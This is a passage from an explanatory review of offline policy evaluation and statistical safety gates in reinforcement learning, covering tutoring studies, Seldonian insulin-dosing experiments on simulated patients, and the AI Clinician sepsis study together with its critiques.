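For the two large groups, the method chose the same policy as the best standard methods, so its advantage over them comes entirely from the two small groups. Weighted by group size, the average gains are about 16.1 for the method and 10.9 for the best standard methods, a difference of 48% rather than 136%.

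*Get a Head Start* (Gao, Yang and Chi, 2024) reports the number of students behind each small group's results. Among students who rushed, four received the new method's choice and four received the standard choice. Even if all four in one set outscored all four in the other, a rank test would give a p-value of about 0.03, before any correction for testing several groups. Among students who overused hints, two are compared with three.

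The published intervals make these results look more certain than they are. For the two hint users, the 95% interval runs from 10.1 to 53.3. It appears to be the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which is a range for individual students in a large sample. With two students and a standard deviation of 11, the usual 95% interval for the average runs from about −67 to 131.

*Get a Head Start* reports on 140 students with exactly the same group sizes, so it almost certainly describes the same semester and isn't a replication either. The seventh semester in *HOPE* may also be the same one. The claimed 208% improvement closely matches the class averages in *HOPE*, where 0.167 is 209% higher than 0.054. It can't be relative to the old policy's average in earlier semesters, which was only 0.9. The papers differ in the number of semesters, the number of problems and how the policies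 were trained, so the overlap is not certain. If it is real, all three papers rest on a single classroom test.

The comparison shows that accurate estimates don't always lead to good choices. Gao and colleagues report that the best standard method with artificial records and the new method were each off by 3 points for the policy they selected, but the standard method selected a weaker policy. Grouping students using more of their work rarely helped the standard methods, which still chose the weaker policy in 50 of 55 variations.

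### A mathematics tutor that seemed to help the lowest scorers

In *Reinforcement learning tutor better supported lower performers in a math task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2024) used an offline estimate to choose a policy in advance for a tutor that teaches children about volume through a story. They gave children in grades 3 to 5 a chat companion that could offer a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The policy chose among these replies based on information such as the child's first test score, mathematics anxiety and failed attempts. The reward depended mainly on how many test questions the child newly got right.

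In the first study, the policy changed as more children used the tutor, and it was still changing when the study ended. The researchers wanted a single fixed policy for a second study with a different group of children, who were less wealthy on average. They considered 108 training set-ups. Some trained a policy to imitate the average behaviour of the first study's policies, while others searched for a policy with a high importance-weighted estimate.

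They chose among the set-ups using essentially the procedure that Nie, Brunskill and their colleagues had recommended after Refraction. They randomly split the first study's children into halves ten times, each time training every set-up on one half and scoring it on the other by weighted importance sampling.

An imitation policy came out best, with higher estimated performance than the first study's changing policy in most of the splits. Imitation policies stay close to the policies that produced the records, which keeps their importance weights moderate. Ruan and colleagues did not compute a lower bound or set a performance threshold.

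Both studies compared the tutor with a version that had neither the story nor the companion. The table shows the average improvement on an eight-question test.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the companion | 258 | 17 |
| Children without it | 68 | 18 |
| Improvement with the companion | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Improvement without it | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| p-value, rank test | 0.20 | 0.28 |

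Neither overall difference was statistically significant. In the first study, the averages differed by about twice the standard error, but the rank test showed little difference. That could happen if a minority of children gained a lot while most gained about the same as the control group.

The lowest scorers are the most likely such minority. Children who had answered at most two questions correctly on the first test improved by an average of 2.02 in the first study and 2.29 in the second, more than similar children in the control groups. But in the second study, only seven children with the companion and about five in the control group had scored this low. The difference in that study (p = 0.013) was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in the first study was not significant either. The same pattern in two different populations is encouraging, but the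 second study was far too small to confirm it. Reliably detecting even an overall difference of 0.4 questions would take roughly 400 children in each group.

The second study could not test the offline estimate, because that estimate compared the imitation policy with the policies from the first study, while the live trial compared it with a tutor that had no companion. Children with the companion also spent longer on the task. Ruan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the benefit, since children at every level spent more time but mainly the lowest scorers gained. To find out whether the learned policy caused the benefit, a trial would need a third group whose companion gave randomly selected replies.

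## Insulin dosing for simulated people with type 1 diabetes

A bad insulin policy can do more harm than a bad teaching policy, because it can put a patient in a coma. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, Science, 2019) describes a safety test for insulin policies, using only simulated patients. The tests described so far check whether a new policy's overall performance is at least as good as the old one's. This one checks whether the new policy causes more low blood sugar, and a separate score is then used to choose the best of the policies that pass.

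### A dose with two adjustable settings

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into muscle and liver. Many of them inject a dose before each meal, which a simple calculator can work out:

dose = (current blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. CF is how much one unit lowers blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Both vary from person to person, so they need tuning. The target blood glucose in the experiment was 108 mg/dL.

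Suppose someone's blood sugar is 158 mg/dL, their target is 108, and they are about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. If the right settings for them are CR = 10 and CF = 12.5, they need 50/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units of insulin. With CR = 8.5 and CF = 10, the calculator recommends about 12 units. The two extra units would lower their blood sugar to about 82 mg/dL, roughly 26 below the target. If they had also overestimated the meal by 10 grams, it would fall to about 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia.

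High blood sugar does most of its damage over years, but low blood sugar can cause confusion, coma or death within hours. Repeated moderate episodes of low blood sugar also make people worse at noticing the next one. No dosing rule can completely prevent low blood sugar, so a gate can at most require that a new policy doesn't make it more common.

Thomas and colleagues scored each day twice. The main score takes the blood glucose G at every minute and averages

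−(G − 108)²/1623 when G is below 108, and −(G − 108)²/3246 when it is above.

A low reading therefore lowers the score twice as much as a high one equally far from the target. The low-sugar score, L, uses the same formula for readings below 108 and assigns zero to readings above it. Both scores are at best zero.

### The simulated patient

The patient was "adult#003" in version 3.2 of T1DMS, a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials of diabetes treatments. It uses equations to calculate how meals and insulin change blood glucose minute by minute. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times, so the same settings could give a good day or a bad one.

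The set-up left out much of what makes dosing hard. The simulated patient never exercised, although exercise can change blood glucose considerably. The calculator did not account for insulin still active from earlier injections, and the background dose that people take between meals stayed constant. The patient's glucose was also very well controlled from the start, averaging about 112 mg/dL and staying at or below 70 for only 1% of the day, or 15 minutes.

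In the experiment, a doctor specifies a range for each setting, CR from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15. Under the old policy, the calculator draws a new pair at random from these ranges every morning. The ranges include nearly ideal settings, around CR = 10, but also the dangerous corner from the worked example, where the simulated patient often had low blood sugar. A new policy draws from smaller ranges inside the old ones. Each trajectory is one day with a single random decision, so there is no product of weights that could become very large.

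### A gate on harm

Let D be the recorded days and a(D) the range that the algorithm returns after analysing them. For any range θ, define its added harm as

h(θ) = (average L under the old range) − (average L under θ),

which is positive if θ makes low blood sugar worse. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr( h(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

with δ = 0.05. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such guarantees Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. They call this one quasi-Seldonian because it uses Student t bounds, which are approximate.

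A user can replace L with any other daily measure of harm without knowing which settings cause that harm, which is the main practical attraction of the approach. The alternative is to include a penalty for harm in the main score, but it is hard to know in advance how large the penalty must be.

Seldonian algorithms usually select one candidate on part of the data and test it on the rest, as in the gate from the first section. Here there were only 27 possible new ranges, fixed in advance, each covering a quarter of the old range's area. The algorithm could therefore test them all on the full data:

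1. Compute an upper bound on the old range's average L.
2. Compute a lower bound on the average L of each of the 27 candidates.
3. Discard every candidate whose lower bound is below the old range's upper bound.
4. Return the remaining candidate with the best estimated main score. If none remains, return "No Solution Found", and the patient keeps the old range.

The 28 bounds share the permitted 5% error, so each may fail only 0.18% of the time.

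A candidate covers a quarter of the area, so days with settings inside the candidate's range have an importance weight of 4 and all other days have a weight of 0. The algorithm then uses a correction for candidates that rule out some of the old policy's actions, which here means ignoring the days outside the candidate's range and taking a plain average of the rest.

The table shows roughly how much evidence this leaves. The last column is the improvement in average L that a candidate must show to pass, in units of L's day-to-day standard deviation, which is assumed to be the same under both policies.

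| Days of records | Expected days inside one candidate's range | Improvement needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 or 8 | 2.2 |
| 75 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 180 | 45 | 0.7 |
| 365 | 91 | 0.5 |

The actual requirement was lower, because the researchers also used a model to remove some of the noise, much as Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator does. The model was another setting of T1DMS that responds similarly to adult#003. It did not work well for choosing doses, since the settings that were best for it often caused hypoglycaemia, but it predicted good and bad days well enough to reduce the noise. This model shares its underlying equations with adult#003, so a model of a real person would probably help less.

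Exact bounds would have needed far too much data. If glucose can never fall below 36 mg/dL, L is never below about −3.2. A Hoeffding bound with a margin of 0.02, about the size of the differences that matter here, would then need nearly 900 years of records, and the empirical Bernstein bound would need almost 30.

On the days inside a candidate's range, the patient actually used that candidate's settings. The experiment therefore resembles a live test in which 27 overlapping policies each run on a random quarter of the days. This explains why a few months of records are enough, but it also means the safety check cannot protect the patient while the data are being collected. Until the algorithm returns a solution, the patient has to use settings from the whole range, including its dangerous corner.

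### Results over 200 trials

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials. The gate approved its first changes after about one month of data, and after about five months it approved a change in every trial. No approved range increased low blood sugar. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), reported three to six months instead.

Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, below the permitted 5%. But a trial in which the algorithm changes nothing also counts as a success. If, with a small amount of data, the algorithm made a change in only 20 of the 200 trials, zero failures among those 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per approved change. Without the noise-reducing model, the algorithm sometimes approved harmful ranges, though in well under 5% of trials.

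As with Daedalus, the chance of error allowed in each test adds up over repeated tests, so a clinic that reran the algorithm every five days would have no guarantee left after 100 days.

The approved ranges slightly raised the time spent above 180 mg/dL, by minutes a day at most. This shows that the gate prevents only the harm it measures. When the researchers instead required the algorithm to avoid increasing time above 180 mg/dL, it returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates, and each would have either broken this constraint or lowered the main score.

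The printed algorithm does not check that the returned range improves on the old one's main score. A range with a very high CR would give too little insulin, pass the low-sugar test easily and leave the patient with high blood sugar. If it were the only range to pass, the algorithm would return it. This didn't happen in the main experiment, where every approved change improved the main score. Adding the main score as a second constraint would prevent it but would require more data.

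The researchers also tried other measures and patients, with 32 trials for each combination. The algorithm needed more data when harm was measured as the share of time at or below 70 mg/dL, probably because many days have no such readings and so provide little information about which settings are safer. When it started from a worse range, with CR from 20 to 30 and CF from 5 to 10, the algorithm reduced both low and high blood sugar. It also stayed well below the 5% limit on all ten adults in the simulator, even though the initial range suited some of them badly.

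### Was the comparison fair?

The rival algorithm used the same records, the same 27 candidates and the same noise reduction, but had no constraint. It returned the candidate with the highest estimated main score. With little data, it often chose a range that increased low blood sugar, even though the main score penalises low readings twice as heavily as high ones.

This shows that a penalty for harm does not prevent harm when the estimates are noisy. But the rival was also at a disadvantage unrelated to the penalty, because it could not keep the old range. With five days of records, about one day falls inside each candidate's range, so any sensible analyst would wait for more data. A fairer rival would have changed the settings only if the lower bound on the main score showed an improvement.

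The researchers tested that gate as one of their alternative constraints, and it reliably avoided lowering the main score. It might also have prevented most of the increases in low blood sugar, because the two scores largely agreed for this patient. The case for a separate measure of harm is much clearer in the test on high blood sugar, where improving the main score meant breaking the constraint.

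By about 75 days, the unconstrained algorithm returned harmful ranges at most about 5% of the time. Changes began to pass the gate frequently at about the same point. Thomas and colleagues take this as evidence that the guarantee requires little extra data, which seems right. The timing also means that waiting 75 days and then trusting the estimates would have done nearly as well for adult#003. The gate's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the right waiting time, which would differ between patients.

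### What an average hides

The constraint applies to the average of L over many days, so a policy can satisfy it by replacing frequent mild lows with a rare emergency. An hour at 65 mg/dL every day has the same average L as 12 hours at 40 mg/dL once a month, but most doctors would consider the 12-hour low far worse.

One remedy is to penalise deep lows more steeply. Another is to score any day with a severe low −1 and every other day 0, so that the gate limits how often such days happen. But to show with 95% confidence that severe lows occur on fewer than 1% of days, one needs about 300 days inside the candidate's range with no severe low. That would take more than three years of records, before any correction for testing 27 candidates.

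The t bound is also riskier for measuring harm than for measuring clicks, because the rare extreme values are terrible days. A sample that misses them gives a bound that is too high, and a dangerous policy may pass the gate. With clicks, missing the rare extreme values usually makes the gate too strict.

Suppose 180 days of records contain nine days with a severe low, and a candidate range is no safer than the old one. Each of the nine days has a one in four chance of falling inside the candidate's range, so there is a 7.5% chance that none does. If none does, the candidate's record has no severe lows and no variation, so its t bound is exactly 0. The upper bound for the old range is just below 0, so the candidate passes. This 7.5% chance of wrongly passing is far above the 0.18% error permitted for each candidate.

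The main experiment's score is less vulnerable because it also counts mild lows, which are common. A patient who has severe lows without many mild ones would be harder to protect.

### A second run that anyone can repeat

T1DMS is closed software, but a Seldonian Toolkit tutorial from the same line of research, *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, includes code for a similar experiment. That experiment uses simglucose, an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of T1DMS.

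| | 2019 experiment | Toolkit tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient | adult#003 | adult#008 |
| Initial range of CR | 8.5 to 11 | 5 to 15 |
| Initial range of CF | 10 to 15 | 15 to 25 |
| Possible new ranges | 27, each a quarter of the area | Any square with a third of the area |
| Records used for the safety test | All | Half |
| Trials | 200 | 100 |
| First approved changes | About 1 month | About 15 days |
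| A change in every trial | About 5 months | About 1,000 days |
| Harmful changes approved | None | None |

The competing method without a constraint again chose harmful ranges, here with up to 100 days of data. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

In the tutorial, the algorithm at first chose both the size and the position of the new range. It kept shrinking the range until only a few recorded days fell inside, and those happened to be good ones. Penalising small ranges didn't fully solve the problem, so the tutorial fixed the size. A doctor who wanted a single best pair of settings would face an extreme version of the same problem, because no recorded day would match the pair exactly.

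Approval after 15 days rests on only two or three days of data, because half of the days go into the safety test and a third of those fall inside the candidate's range. With a t bound, two days with almost no low readings would be enough to pass.

A new range could also pass the test and still be deadly, because it only had to beat a very poor initial range. The harm score in the code depends on the fifth power of how far glucose falls below 108 mg/dL, although the formula printed in the tutorial omits the power. The worst possible score is about −29, and the initial range averaged −5.4, which is equivalent to spending nearly a fifth of every day at 36 mg/dL. On some simulated days, glucose fell so low that the program stopped and gave the rest of the day the worst score.

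The threshold of −5.4 came from 5,000 extra simulated days under the initial range, and the test treated it as exact. A doctor would have to estimate it from the patient's own records, as the 2019 algorithm did, and allow for error in the estimate.

The tutorial ends with the claim that the approach also works for the simulator's other patients. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that many of the 30 patients reach impossible glucose levels within hours under all reasonable settings, and that no policy search can therefore help them.

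The steeper penalty reduces the problem of averages. Under the fifth-power score, an hour a day at 65 mg/dL counts the same as three hours a month at 40 mg/dL, instead of 12 hours a month under the 2019 score.

### Patients who change

Both experiments assume that the patient's body responds to insulin in the same way throughout, but real people's sensitivity to insulin varies over time. Chandak and colleagues tested their forecasting method, which fits a smooth curve to past performance, on a simulated patient whose insulin sensitivity and rate of sugar absorption swung between two known states. The doctor's initial settings were close to ideal for the patient's starting condition. The test that new settings had to pass bounded overall performance rather than a separate measure of harm.

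At a 95% safety level, the forecasting method failed about 5% of the time, even though the patient's performance did not follow the kind of curve it assumes. A standard gate that did not account for change failed far more often. It did worst when the patient changed slowly, because the bounds stayed narrow while the average of past days became a less accurate estimate of current performance. Fast changes make the records noisier, which widens the bounds, so the gate keeps the old settings.

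Chandak and colleagues give exact figures only for a companion test, a simulated shop whose customers' interests change with the seasons. The standard gate let a worse policy into use 20% of the time at the slowest rate of change and 12% at the fastest, while the forecasting method did so 5% to 7% of the time. Neither method let a worse policy through when customers' interests stayed the same.

For the diabetes patient, the two methods improved average performance by similar amounts. The standard gate sometimes found better settings than the forecasting method, but it also approved some that were worse than the doctor's, which offset the gain. An average over many patients would not show this difference, which matters a great deal to the patients who got the worse settings.

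### What decided the start of trials in people

Thomas and colleagues state that their algorithm is not meant for clinical use as it stands. They recommend that any clinical version account for active insulin and exercise, and possibly adjust the background dose. They also recommend first testing it in simulations that match the planned treatment more closely. Doctors would also have to decide which harm to constrain.

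Researchers have since tested learned insulin dosing in people, but no trial appears to have started because a lower bound on a policy's performance exceeded a set threshold. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented route to testing in people. It used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to train a system that learned partly by imitating doctors' doses and partly by planning with a model of how patients respond. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin, so this dosing problem differs from the one in the type 1 simulations.

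Wang and colleagues did compute an importance-weighted estimate of the policy's performance, but only as one of several comparisons with other methods. Before the trial, they relied on the judgement of doctors:

1. A panel of three specialists, who did not know which doses came from the system, compared its recommendations with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients.
2. The panel compared the system's plans with the treatment that patients at another hospital had received, and preferred the system's plan about 65% of the time.
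3. Doctors reviewed 40 of its plans for current patients at the bedside and used the ones they accepted.

The trial treated 16 hospital patients for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the recommended doses twice a day, could reject any of them, and accepted 90%. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and nobody had a severe low. The trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the system and how much from hospital meals and close supervision. Seeing no severe lows in 16 patients is also compatible with a true rate of up to 17% of patients.

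In *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (2024), Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues followed 15 adults with type 1 diabetes for 16 weeks while a system learned to adjust each person's doses. The share of time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) fell from 5.3% to 1.8% after high-fat meals, and from 5.3% to 1.4% after meals followed by exercise. This trial also had no control group, and it mainly tested whether the approach was feasible.

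Randomised trials have since tested related systems. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* compared a dosing system with doctors for patients with type 2 diabetes. Endocrinologists decided on any change in the type of insulin treatment before patients entered either group. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) tested a type 1 diabetes system that uses Bayesian statistics rather than reinforcement learning.

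*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, a study of insulin dosing after heart surgery, comes closest to showing a policy that passes a gate. In records from 920 patients, the learned policy had an estimated average reward of 0.0, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06, while the doctors' interval ran from −1.37 to −1.20. In a second group of 649 patients, the policy's interval ran from −0.74 to −0.52 and the doctors' from −1.16 to −0.89. A gate that required the policy's lower end to exceed the doctors' upper end would have approved the policy both times. The researchers instead had clinicians assess its recommended doses.

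Their caution seems justified. The policy's estimate was lower in the second group of patients than in the first, and the drop was about nine times the distance from the first estimate to the lower end of its interval. The estimated advantage over doctors shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. An interval computed from one group of patients accounts for chance in who was included, but not for differences between that group and the next.

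As of mid-2026, learned dosing was not part of routine care. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* classes it as an emerging research tool. Automated insulin pumps were already in wide use, but the successful systems that Thomas and colleagues list use conventional control algorithms. Engineers understand the stability of these algorithms much better than that of reinforcement learning.

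## Sepsis treatment: a policy selected by its lower bound from hospital records

The insulin researchers applied their gate only to simulated patients. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used a lower bound to choose a treatment policy from the records of real intensive care patients. They evaluated the policy on held-out records and did not use it to treat anyone in the study. These records are much harder to interpret than logs from websites and games that chose actions at random, because doctors made the recorded decisions.

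Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave organs short of blood, but too much fluid can also do harm. Doctors disagree about the right balance, so similar patients receive different treatment. The researchers hoped to learn from those differences.

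### 750 kinds of patient and 25 treatments

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on records from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of data per patient into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, age and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar steps into 750 states.

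At each step, the policy chooses one of five levels of fluid (none or one of four dose ranges) and one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 combinations. The return is 100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, discounted by 1% per step.

The researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment and computed the policy with the highest expected return in the resulting model. They ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times, to restrict the policy to treatments that doctors used fairly often.

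### The best of 500 lower bounds

They repeated this process 500 times, each time training on a different random 80% of the patients. They estimated each policy's performance on the remaining 20%, about 3,400 patients, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. The policy with the highest 95% lower bound became the AI Clinician. This lower bound was above a 95% upper bound on the doctors' performance. Komorowski and colleagues plot these bounds but do not give their values.

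They tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. These records did not include survival at 90 days, so the return depended on survival in hospital.

| | Doctors | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimated return | 56.9 | 84.5 |
| Middle half of the bootstrap estimates | 54.7 to 58.8 | 84.3 to 87.7 |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 17% | 30% |

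Choosing the highest of 500 lower bounds in the first stage inflated the selected bound. If all 500 policies were equally good and their estimates independent, the highest 95% lower bound would typically be about 1.4 standard errors above the true value. The actual inflation was probably smaller because the 500 test sets overlapped. The researchers set a demanding standard by using the upper bound for the highest of their estimates of the doctors' performance.

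Komorowski and colleagues say that the AI Clinician's lower bound consistently exceeded this threshold once they had built enough models. But the highest of many noisy bounds tends to rise as more models are built.

The test on other hospitals avoids this problem because the researchers had already settled on one policy. It is the stronger evidence, but it still depends on how many patients the estimate used and whether the weights were right.

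### Estimates that match single patients

For the evaluation, the researchers assumed that the AI Clinician would choose its preferred treatment with probability 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 24. This gives every patient some weight, but often very little. If doctors were equally likely to choose either of two treatments, a patient who received the non-preferred one at a single step has 1/2,376 of the weight of a patient who received the preferred one. A few patients whose treatments almost always matched the AI Clinician's preferences can therefore determine nearly the whole estimate.

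The published figures suggest this happened. A survivor with a full 72 hours of data, or 18 steps, has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3, and one with 14 steps has a return of about 87.75. These are almost exactly the ends of the range in the table. In another analysis, the researchers delayed the slower laboratory results by four hours, because doctors would not have had them immediately. The lower quartile and median were then both 85.1, which is the return of a survivor with 17 steps, and the upper quartile was 86.0, which is the return of one with 16.

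An average over many patients, with varied lengths of stay and some deaths, would be unlikely to match all of these values. A simpler explanation is that one survivor, or a few with equally long records, had nearly all the weight in many bootstrap samples.

The bootstrap cannot correct for this. If every heavily weighted patient in the data survived, they also survive in every resample, so the lower bound stays high. Even 25 equally weighted patients with no deaths would be compatible with a death rate of up to 11%, compared with the hospital death rate of 16.4% in these records.

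In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) counted the patients whose treatment matched a similar policy. They used 19,275 patients from the same Boston database and also sorted them into 750 states. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The policies in the table always choose one treatment in each state, so a patient gets zero weight if any treatment they received differs from the policy's choice.

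| Policy | Test patients with any weight | Average length of their records |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 of 3,855 | 15 hours |
| Doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 of 3,855 | 24 hours |

The average stay in the data was 52 hours, so the patients who counted toward the estimate were also unusual. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the equivalent number of equally weighted patients would be lower still because the weights are unequal. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), they conclude that such records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments.

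*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics by Komorowski and colleagues, points out that the AI Clinician avoids treatments that doctors almost never used. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. Avoiding rare treatments is sensible, but it does not guarantee enough data. If doctors chose the preferred treatment 5% of the time at each decision, only one patient in 8,000 would receive it at three decisions in a row.

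### Probabilities that nobody recorded

The importance weights also require the doctors' action probabilities, which hospitals do not record. An analyst can estimate them from how often doctors chose each treatment in each state. With 750 states and 25 treatments, there are 18,750 probabilities to estimate from roughly 200,000 decisions in the training data, or about ten decisions per probability.

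Small errors in the estimated probabilities of clinicians' treatment choices multiply over a patient's stay. If the true probability is 0.5 at every step and the estimate is 0.4, the weight is 25% too high after one step and about 23 times too high after 14. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that affects every patient equally, but not one that varies between patients, such as an error mainly affecting those who were less ill.

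The learned policy also depends on how patient records are grouped into states, and no one knows which grouping best captures what doctors respond to. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a clustering algorithm from different random starting points, with 100 states each time, the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatment choices.

Komorowski and colleagues tested how much this matters for their bound by keeping the AI Clinician's policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy 500 times from different groupings of the training data. The AI Clinician's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the estimates. In the other third, a rule requiring this result before adopting the new policy would have kept the existing treatment, although neither the new policy nor the doctors' decisions had changed.

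A bootstrap interval computed from one grouping leaves out this uncertainty. Selecting the policy with the highest bound can make the problem worse, since that bound may be high partly because the grouping happens to inflate it.

### Why more records do not remove the bias

Doctors also act on things that the records leave out, such as how a patient looks. Sometimes the records contain the reason for a decision, but averaging the data over four-hour steps hides it. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover on vasopressors within one step. The average for that step may look normal, as if the doctor had given the drug for no reason. Komorowski and colleagues accept that the steps are coarse and describe them as a compromise with the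 available data.

To see the effect of a hidden reason, suppose a group of patients all have the same recorded state, but doctors can see that half of them are getting worse.

| | Stable patients | Worsening patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share given a vasopressor | 20% | 80% |
| Survival with the drug | 92% | 68% |
| Survival without it | 90% | 60% |

The drug helps both groups. Under current practice, 78.4% of patients survive, and if doctors stopped giving the drug, only 75% would. But four out of five untreated patients in the records were stable, so 84% of untreated patients survived. An analyst who sees only the recorded state would expect 84% of all patients to survive if doctors withheld the drug.

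The next table shows what happens if the hospital tests a policy of never giving the drug, using the current survival rate as the threshold.

| Patients in the records | Typical 95% lower bound on survival | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.0% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 82.1% | Over 99% |
| 20,000 | 83.4% | Practically 100% |

The harmful policy fails slightly more often than it passes with 200 patients, but it is almost certain to pass with 20,000. The margin shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.6, while the estimate remains 9 points too high because every new record has the same flaw.

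Recording which patients were worsening would fix the problem. Each untreated stable patient would then have a weight of 1.25 and each untreated worsening patient a weight of 5, which gives the correct 75%. But analysts cannot tell from the log alone that anything is missing, so Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians which information guides their decisions and checking that the data include it.

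### A policy that never treats anyone

The AI Clinician study contained a warning sign of this kind. Its researchers also estimated the performance of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that on the published chart, this policy outperformed the doctors in most of the 500 models. Similarly, Gottesman and colleagues found in their own analysis that never treating anyone scored highest on one of their estimators.

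Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimate for this policy counts only patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. That is probably right, but it also means that the weights failed to make the untreated patients represent everyone, which is impossible if doctors almost always treat the sickest.

This is more dangerous than the lack of overlap at the coffee shop, where missing trajectories counted as zero and made the bound too low. Using weighted importance sampling amounts to assuming that the missing patients would do as well as the others, so the bound can be too high when the missing patients are the sickest.

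The reply argues that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this bias, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. This is a fair point, since hidden severity tends to make treatment look harmful. However, Komorowski and colleagues also say the policy mostly recommends low vasopressor doses and less fluid. If doctors reserve high doses for the sickest patients, low doses will look better than they are. The records are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

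Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using hourly data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues object that this is a single patient and a different model, trained on a narrower group. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the AI Clinician would have treated that patient, but it shows that a policy from a similar method can have a high estimated return and still make an alarming recommendation.

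To defend their model of how patients respond to treatment, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This checks the model only for treatments that doctors already gave. In the fractions tutor example, two models matched the old policy's results equally well but disagreed completely about a new policy.

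The study's other main evidence was that patients died least often when their doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same comparison for their learned policy, random treatment and no treatment, and all three showed a similar pattern. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to reduce deaths among patients whose doses match it. Komorowski and colleagues later acknowledged that their comparison also averaged the differences over a patient's stay, so a litre too much fluid followed by a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

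### What became of the AI Clinician

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for further development and prospective tests. A less cautious trade press article, *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, a claim that an estimate of average return cannot establish.

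Later research has used the AI Clinician to study how doctors react to its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment with 24 patient scenarios and doses suggested by the system. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) also based its study of clinicians on the system. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses it as an example in discussing safety and accountability. This research can show whether doctors would follow the advice and who would be responsible for the result, but not whether patients would live longer.

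### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study examined the narrower question of when to add vasopressin in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin as a second. According to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, current guidelines recommend adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The best time to start it is still uncertain.

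*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) developed a policy for deciding every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. The study trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
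|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The researchers used weighted importance sampling to compare the rule with the doctors. The estimated difference in return was 31 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52, so the rule would have passed a test that required the lower end to exceed zero. With only the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the rule would have failed.

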